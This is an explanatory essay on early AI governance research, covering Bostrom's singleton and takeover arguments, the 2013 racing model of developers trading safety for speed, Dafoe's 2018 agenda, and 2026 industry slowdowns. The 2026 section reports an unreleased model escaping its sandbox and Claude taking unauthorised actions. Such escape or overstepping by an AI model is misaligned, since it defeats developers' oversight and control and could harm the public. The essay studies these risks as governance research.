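# How early AI governance research (2017–2020) recast the problem of superintelligence

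## The single-project picture and the researchers who widened it

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of them. The study became a field between about 2017 and 2020, mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. Its founders inherited the subject of superintelligence from philosophers and computer scientists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at all, or nearly all, important tasks. Much of the earlier writing was about how a single project could build such a machine and keep control of it. The Oxford group asked how states, firms and publics could get through the arrival of advanced AI together, and how they should share what it brings.

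Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute in 2005, gave the single-project picture its best-known form in a 2014 book and later co-wrote one of the main texts that moved beyond it.

### How one project could come to decide the future

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked whether people could build a "seed" AI and set its starting conditions so that they would survive an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a rise in machine ability that feeds on itself: an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, the improved version does the research better, and the cycle repeats. Miles Brundage, who joined the institute in 2016, gives Bostrom's formula for it in a review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*:

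rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human developers supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence also increases optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still, and if it rises steeply enough, growth tapers off. Bostrom did not rule out a slow "takeoff", his word for the climb to superintelligence, but he wanted readers to take a fast or moderate one seriously.

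The faster AI improves, the more a small head start matters. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, Katja Grace (2014) reports Bostrom's finding that leading technology projects of the past were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Suppose a second AI project follows exactly the leader's path, six months behind. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead at any moment. If it doubles every two weeks, thirteen doublings fit into the same six months, and the leader is some 8,000 times ahead.

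A large enough lead gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Finally, the leader uses this advantage to stop everyone else from catching up and becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. He thought a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a human group to do this. To illustrate, a commenter on Grace's guide called Larks suggested that if the United States after 1945 had faced even odds of world hegemony and destruction, it would probably have declined the gamble, while a machine indifferent to risk might accept it.

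People have doubted each step of this argument. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills with no single way to improve them all, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Grace found little evidence that technologies improve faster with more funding, which casts doubt on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit machine intelligence, as it perhaps limits human intelligence. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, pointed out in a contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete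 everyone else, while a 1,000-fold jump would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

Christiano did agree that very fast change would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. So he and Bostrom differed mainly over how likely an abrupt jump was. Grace raised a separate doubt that applies even if such a jump occurs. Copies of one AI might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners across society could control different copies. She thought this was the usual outcome with new technologies. Whether it would hold for AI depends on who owns the copies and what they are allowed to do with them, which a theory of takeoff speed cannot settle.

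### Why a singleton looked both useful and dangerous

Bostrom had worked out the idea of a singleton well before the book. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed the following year, he wrote that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spread to everyone and enforced itself. A singleton might contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does, or it might be a machine that guaranteed security in the background and otherwise left people alone.

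Bostrom thought all of these could be useful because they could solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. It could also block evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes, and prevent the extreme inequality that would follow if one state, elite group or individual used a decisive technological lead to seize enormous resources. Bostrom noted that the winner in such a case might itself form a singleton, but he argued that people could arrange a fairer distribution if they set one up before anyone gained that lead.

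The danger of a singleton is that its failures would affect everyone. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign ideas filter in, and more successful neighbours serve as a model for reform. None of these correctives works on a bad singleton, and better surveillance or mind control could make it permanent. Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have real power would also be dangerous.

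Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth in the scale of political organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of sovereign states also rose during the twentieth century as international bodies multiplied. He also acknowledged that some technologies, such as surveillance, could favour centralised control, while others, such as cryptography, could make it harder.

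### What the 2014 book already held

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote about politics as well as a single machine and its makers. Even in the chapter on decisive strategic advantage, he considered whether governments would monitor promising projects or take them over, whether they might fail to notice a small one, and how the number of people who work on a project differs from the number who control it.

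He gave another chapter to multipolar scenarios, in which several actors hold significant power and none controls the rest. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an instalment of the reading guide from the following year, he assumed that cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in an economy with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Total income is very large, but all of it goes to owners of capital, which now includes AI, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If new people and new digital minds draw resources from a common pool, their numbers are likely to grow until the resources run short, and software can multiply far faster than people. A rule that parents must provide for their offspring from their own resources would avoid this.

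The chapter on strategy is a more direct forerunner of governance research. In it Bostrom discussed cooperation between rival projects and proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Brundage agreed with the principle but complained about the lack of means to carry it out. For example, Bostrom had recommended collaboration without suggesting how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

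*AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe's research agenda for the new field, recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, especially the four chapters on the intelligence explosion, decisive strategic advantage, multipolar scenarios and strategy. The later researchers, then, mostly changed how much attention each topic received. Bostrom had given multipolar outcomes little space, and that imbalance persists in parts of the field. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge said that people roughly know what the singleton case involves, while a world of many competing AIs remains "fairly underexplored".

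### The Oxford group and its money

In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, but the chapter on AI outgrew it. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his colleagues then increasingly saw that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy safe AI was a separate set of problems. In 2017 the institute launched a Governance of AI Program under Dafoe, who was then at Yale and had previously studied the causes of war and peace. By the end of 2018 the group was called the Centre for the Governance of AI and, by Dafoe's (2018) count in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates.

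Until 2016 about 60% of the institute's money had come through the Oxford Martin School, which the technology writer James Martin funded. Funding grew after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to set up, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Bostrom's book had helped to attract this money. Open Philanthropy's chief executive named it among the things that had convinced him AI risk was important, according to *AI*, a case study the University of Oxford prepared for a national research assessment. The governance group also received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and a share of a $250,000 grant for work with the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

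These origins influenced the choice of subject. Dafoe explains in the preface to his agenda that he concentrates on extreme risks because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes. He adds that this focus does not necessarily mean such outcomes are probable, or even that they matter most.

The main texts appeared in quick succession. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had circulated a model of racing AI developers in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. In 2017 Bostrom examined whether AI developers should share their research openly, Grace and colleagues released a large survey of AI researchers' forecasts, and Dafoe finished a first draft of his agenda. A widely reported study of malicious uses of AI, Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy and Dafoe's agenda all came out in 2018, the agenda in August. In 2019 Eric Drexler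 published his alternative to the single superintelligent agent, and Dafoe was presenting work with Remco Zwetsloot on structural risk, which arises from interactions among many actors and technologies, with no single careless or malicious party to blame. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, a plan for sharing extreme AI profits that extends an idea in *Superintelligence*. A chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on what good policy for superintelligence would look like was also published that year, after earlier versions had circulated for at least two years. In September Dafoe (2020) described in *AI governance* how such research could make a difference.

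By then the Future of Humanity Institute was in trouble with its university. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of the £13.3 million went unspent. The governance centre, by then the institute's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and by 2024 Sandberg ranked it among the field's leading institutions. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he warns that he writes as an insider. Bostrom published another book, *Deep Utopia*, in 2024.

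### Governance and safety, transformative AI and superintelligence

Dafoe distinguishes AI safety, which studies the technical question of how to build AI that behaves as intended, from AI governance, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Governance researchers try to raise the odds that those people have the goals, incentives, time, training and support to build and use AI for everyone's benefit. In the slides for a later talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) defined governance descriptively as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and normatively as a good set of such processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones.

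Dafoe also broadened the subject from superintelligence to transformative AI, which his agenda defines as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Superintelligence would certainly count, but so might much narrower systems. Other writers had used "transformative" for anything from the reshuffling of an industry to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Dafoe deliberately chose a meaning between the two. He feared that researchers who watched only for the largest effects would overlook small beginnings, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. The drawback of his definition is that it is loose enough to include a great many technologies.

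Dafoe's argument does not depend on a forecast of superintelligence. "Let's forget about superintelligence," he said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), when the host asked what he would say to sceptics. Even if the technology stopped improving and people only added data, sensors and computing power, he saw risks that do not require a machine to escape its makers' control: mass unemployment, a world economy in the hands of a few firms, near-total surveillance with robots to enforce it, and sensors that could find the submarines on which nuclear deterrence relies.

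Even perfect control would leave some political problems unsolved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that reliably pursues the aims people intend), and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, must also come before it.

Dafoe connected AI safety to governance most clearly in a 2017 talk in Boston on AI and international politics. He relayed a conjecture he found plausible, that aligning an AI with human values may be fairly easy if developers can test the finished system at length before releasing it, as drug companies test drugs, and almost impossible if they cannot. If that is right, safety depends on developers having the time and incentive to run the tests, as well as on their technical skill. They will have less time and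 less incentive when a rival company or country is close behind.

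## A model of several teams racing to build AI

Before AI governance became a field, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave mathematical form to the idea that a close rival leaves developers less room for safety. The paper models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on precautions. It names no countries or companies. It describes what later writers call a race dynamic, in which the gains from being ahead push competitors to give up safety or other values for speed.

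### The rules of the race

Each team has a fixed capability for building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

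Teams care about who wins as well as about avoiding disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

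The payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for a disaster only set the scale, so a team's enmity is what it loses if a rival wins, divided by what it loses in a disaster. Teams that expect a disaster to kill everyone should therefore have low enmity, even if they badly want to win. High enmity is more plausible for teams that play down how bad a disaster would be, or that think a rival's victory would destroy nearly everything they value.

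Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and reducing safety precautions helps a team little. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal, so one can win by reducing its precautions slightly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

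Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, with one cutting its precautions a little and the others responding with cuts of their own, until no team gains from cutting further.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by making up its whole deficit with extra risk, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. If it does this, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

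s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore go no higher than Δ/e. It has no reason to go lower, since it wins anyway and would only be adding risk. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
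| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row. All of the risk comes from the presence of the runner-up, even though it never wins, because a leader with no rival would choose maximum safety. Until safety reaches that maximum, doubling the lead increases safety as much as halving the enmity between the teams.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

With more than two teams, the leader's safety still depends on its margin over the second-best team, but that margin tends to be smaller. On average it is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it falls from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five.

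The authors compared this case, in which everyone knows every team's capability, with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even that, which they thought close to the state of AI research in 2013: people knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. For μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
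|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Increasing enmity raises the risk in every case the paper covers, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

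Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. A team that sees a rival just ahead knows that cutting safety would change the result, whereas a team without this information can only weigh the average chance that it would. A race in which each team knows only its own capability can be more or less risky than one in which all capabilities are public. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% in the first case and 67% in the second.

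Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. They also suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They noted that secrecy, which their result on information seems to favour, can make trust harder to build.

These recommendations reflect only the teams' interests, because the model assigns no payoff to the rest of humanity. The winner's payoff is the same whether a safe AI benefits everyone or lets its owner rule everyone, and the difference affects the losers' payoffs only through their enmity. Merging all the teams would end the race, but it would also recreate the single project of Bostrom's earlier writing and raise the same question of who controls it.

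### Is a bigger lead always safer?

Dafoe's list of propositions to test included the claim that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, and he asked whether this claim was robust. He cited a possible counterexample, an economic model of two firms that innovate repeatedly, which he described as a race that is most intense when the racers are far apart.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that competition is not generally fiercest when firms are closest. A firm invests heavily when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead, and also when it is behind and wants to stop its rival from pulling away. Firms in this model choose only how much effort to make and cannot trade away safety, so the finding does not directly contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. It does point to a limit of that 2013 model, in which the race ends when one team finishes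 and a team that is sure of winning can therefore spend its whole lead on precautions. If the race had no finish line, that team might use its lead to get further ahead.

Results of this kind are also fragile. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), who studied such races experimentally in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, note that small changes in a model's parameters determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched.

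*Safety Not Guaranteed* returns to safety by modeling states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it gambles on the technology to gain an advantage, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. A desperate follower can therefore cause the danger, whereas in the 2013 model the danger comes from a leader who fears being overtaken.

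### What happens when rivals can respond

The 2013 model assumes that a team can choose any level of safety if it accepts slower progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an actor has a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most capable AI it could handle safely. The actor is safe only while its safety range stays above its capability frontier. Safety research extends the range, but a race gives researchers less time with systems at each level of capability, so they learn less before the next level arrives. A racing team may therefore be unable to choose full safety even if it is willing to lose.

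Modellers also disagree about how the size of a disaster affects behaviour. In the basic version of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster but bear the risk themselves, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a catastrophe would hit both rivals whichever of them deployed first. The harm therefore cancels out when each rival compares its options, and they race on however large it is.

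A two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), falls between them. In this model, a perpetual race is possible when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. A firm's choice depends mainly on whether it believes that its own restraint changes the odds of disaster. If it believes otherwise, fear of disaster gives it no reason to slow down.

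Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information from that of *Racing to the Precipice*. They find that "pacing", a deliberately slower advance, is harder to sustain when firms' capabilities are hidden. Each firm would like both to stop but does not want to stop first, and it keeps going if it would learn of its rival's decision only after a long delay. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide whether cutting safety would win the race. When firms can watch each other and respond, each can use that knowledge to make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

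The second assumption looks closer to the industry of 2026, where a few companies watch one another continually. But they have a poor view of one another's progress because they use their best models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by letting rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

The 2013 finding about the number of teams has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* also reports a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

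### Race rhetoric and cooperation between firms

Enmity depends partly on how people talk about their rivals. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They saw real competition, with companies fighting over a small pool of researchers and China announcing plans for global leadership. They warned that both a race and talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. They asked how researchers should respond, and looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

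The model suggests how the rhetoric that concerned Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh could reduce safety. Officials who hear that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may develop a higher e, and those who hear that the rival is just behind may underestimate Δ. In the two-team example, a leader that is 0.4 ahead with e = 0.5 chooses 80% safety. If it wrongly believes its lead is 0.2, it chooses 40%. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh did not measure whether rhetoric has this effect, which can be hard to separate from the effect of the competition that prompts the rhetoric.

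Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered commercial firms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company can improve its expected place in the race by spending less on safety, security and the study of its systems' effects. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut their own spending. In the extreme, firms cut so much that winning is barely worthwhile, even counting the winner's gains in reputation, data, staff and customers who find it hard to switch. All of them would then do better if they could hold to a higher standard together.

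"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which each party's incentives lead to a result that all of them dislike. Firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, share the gains from success and the losses from failure, have little to gain by cheating, and would not suffer much if another firm cheated. Several of these conditions can change. For example, if firms can check each other's precautions, a firm that cheats gains less before the others respond. This account is more hopeful than the 2013 model's equilibrium, in which every team acts alone, but it depends on competitors being able to make and observe commitments.

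### Publishing research

Anyone who accepts the racing model faces a hard question about whether AI developers should publish their work. Publication helps followers catch up, which reduces the lead, Δ. If it halves a lead of 0.2 while e stays at 0.5, the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that if close races are more dangerous, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading.

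Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers different kinds of openness separately. He thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities also looked mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people could use the results. But it could later make the race so close, just as advanced AI arrived, that no team could win while using a safety method that caused any delay.

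The distinction makes sense in the model. Published safety techniques let every team take precautions with less loss of speed, which has much the same effect as a higher μ. Published capabilities narrow the lead and may also reduce enmity, since a team has less to fear from a rival's victory if it will have access to the results. If publication halved both the lead and the enmity in the example above, the risk would stay at 60%.

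Secrecy has another drawback that the model leaves out. A wide lead allows a developer to be careful, but it could also give that developer a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Openness reduces that danger by spreading access, so secrecy can make an accident less likely while making a concentration of power more likely. Bostrom's analysis does not remove this conflict, and how to resolve it depends partly on whether one is more afraid of a careless developer or a domineering one.

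### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 two leading companies slowed some of their work while competing closely. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. By the start of September Anthropic had paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which added that neither company was stopping. Both companies were reacting to warnings, whereas the teams in the 2013 model get no warning before the disaster.

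Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more systematic slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress. Because competition law is an obstacle to such an agreement, he asked for an American antitrust waiver.

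Then on 30 November, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

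The six-week delay seems at first to fit the formula, which implies that a leader can use up its lead on safety but go no further. Six weeks is less than a lead of a few months. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first public response was to echo the call for guardrails. This is some evidence that rivals don't automatically undercut a leader that slows down, though a few days of statements reveal little about what they will do with the six weeks.

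The delay may also have slowed progress much less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026) reported this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thought it slightly too low. The figure comes from a model of AI progress and concerns when dangerous AI arrives, not how much business Anthropic loses by releasing a product later. Still, if it is even roughly right, the delay shows that a company will accept a modest commercial cost, but it is little evidence of whether one would give up its place in the race.

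Less than four weeks before the announcement, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, which gives further reason for doubt. A six-week pause concedes more in a fast race than in a slow one, because rivals make more progress in that time, but it also makes less difference if the company then resumes at double its old speed.

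Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei proposed that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

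In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues that precautions can help a developer as well as hold it back. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If this effect is strong enough, cutting safety also reduces a team's capability, which weakens the trade-off central to the 2013 model.

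He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. This is the main objection of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence while also leading them towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are far from adequate.

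How much a company can achieve by slowing down alone depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so even a leader that devoted its entire margin to safety would run out of time. He therefore thinks it would probably require an international agreement.

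## Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and the first studies of states and publics

In *AI Governance*, his 2018 research agenda, Allan Dafoe gathered questions about advanced AI, including how much time safety takes and who would agree to wait for it. He admits in the preface that the agenda can feel like a "firehose", and most of its 53 pages are questions for other people to answer. The questions rest on his argument that advanced AI could endanger people who had no part in building it, that good institutions could remove most of the danger, and that hardly anyone was working out what those institutions should be.

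### A lab on the edge of a breakthrough

Dafoe begins by supposing that, in a year's time, a leading AI lab sees profound progress ahead. The lab concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas of strategic importance within 6 to 24 months. These areas might include cyber-operations, lie detection, the analysis of satellite images and intercepted signals, persuasion, engineering and perhaps AI research itself. Nobody yet knows which abilities will come first, how they will combine or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for all the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

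Drawing on the survey of AI researchers he had run with Grace and others, Dafoe gave AI of this importance about a 10% chance of arriving within a decade and a 25% chance within two. He added that nobody had shown these researchers to be good forecasters.

Dafoe names four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One is robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, mass manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from publics to leaders, even in today's democracies. Another is war between great powers. A state might attack because it expected AI to give an advantage to whoever struck first, or because it expected a rival to overtake it. AI might also speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it. A third is superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, a danger he thinks is much greater if developers are racing.

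The last is "value erosion", which could happen even if the world escaped the other three. Competitors can end up with a result none of them wants because they repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what keeps them competitive. A country that values privacy might weaken its privacy laws because a rival without such laws gets better data, and then give up something else in the next round.

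Only one of the four dangers requires a machine to escape its makers' control. Totalitarianism and value erosion call for opposite remedies, because the first comes from too much power in one place and the second from nobody having enough power to stop the competition. A would-be dictator would also want to control any authority strong enough to end value erosion.

Dafoe describes all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible. They would be unusually hard to manage because they could be extreme and difficult to predict, and would cross borders and generations. He considers the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them.

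The idea of an externality fits accidents and wars better than it fits totalitarianism. Governments usually deal with externalities by taxing, regulating or punishing whoever causes them. A ruler who uses AI to abolish elections intends the harm and controls the bodies that would do this. Institutions that guard against such a ruler must already exist and be able to resist the people who run them.

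### What safety costs

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters of questions, the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compares them to the problems of building a city. Studying the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like dealing with developers, residents and businesses who want different things, and ideal governance is like looking for a master plan they could all accept.

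Much of the technical cluster is about how suddenly new abilities could arrive. Dafoe explains one possible cause of a jump with a simple function, in which progress equals the smallest of several inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose AI progress requires algorithms, computing power and data together. If computing power and data are at 1 but algorithms are at 0, progress is 0, and years of investment in computers and data seem to have achieved nothing. A breakthrough that raises algorithms to 1 then raises progress to 1 all at once.

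Dafoe also asks which side of a conflict new abilities would favour. A technology is defence-biased if attacking takes relatively more resources than defending. Such technology makes a world of several powers more stable. A technology is destruction-biased if it makes value easy to destroy, though perhaps hard to capture.

The part of this cluster that matters most for governance is the "safety production function", which relates the safety of a system to what goes into it. The inputs include money, computing power, talent, time for evaluation, limits on what the finished system can do, and a culture in which people report risks. Nobody knew the shape of this function in 2018, so Dafoe set out the main views by cost:

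| View | Cost of safety, relative to the cost of developing the system |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% |
| Medium | 10–100% |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100%, perhaps far more |

For a system that costs $1 billion, an easy problem adds at most $100 million, a medium one adds up to $1 billion, and a hard one adds more than that. Dafoe also allowed for delays. A six-week delay to a year's work, for instance, adds about 12%, which is near the bottom of the medium range.

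In the medium case, the outcome depends on incentives as well as engineering. Optimists think companies already have good reasons to be careful because, like bridge builders, they don't want their products to fail. Others expect a few accidents to bring lawsuits, angry customers and regulation that make companies careful. Dafoe notes that this works only if recoverable accidents come before an unrecoverable one. Still others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. In the most pessimistic version, profit, power and overconfidence leave developers too impatient to make their systems safe, even though two more years would have been enough.

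How hard AI is to govern therefore depends on how much performance a developer gives up for extra safety, and on how much wealth or power it gains from slightly better performance, especially compared with a rival. Dafoe thinks ordinary institutions may suffice if both amounts are small, but the world may need "more extreme solutions" if either is large.

Dafoe's agenda addressed the same subject as the racing model, but also considered what kind of safety problem developers would face. For example, if developers could separate a machine's goals from its abilities, outsiders might inspect the goals without learning the developer's technical secrets. Rivals could then check each other at less risk to themselves. If engineers are the only people who can recognise danger, it becomes more important to protect whistleblowers and include scientists in decision-making.

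### Firms, governments, publics and researchers

In the racing model, each team acts like a single person. Dafoe's politics cluster covers the different people and organisations involved, whose interests often conflict.

Researchers want to publish, partly for recognition and partly because they believe in open science, so a company or government that decides to keep its work secret has to persuade or overrule them. Companies want profit, and AI may give the biggest of them a lasting advantage. More customers provide more data, which improves the product and attracts still more customers. An AI service is also expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more user, so a few firms could take most of the market.

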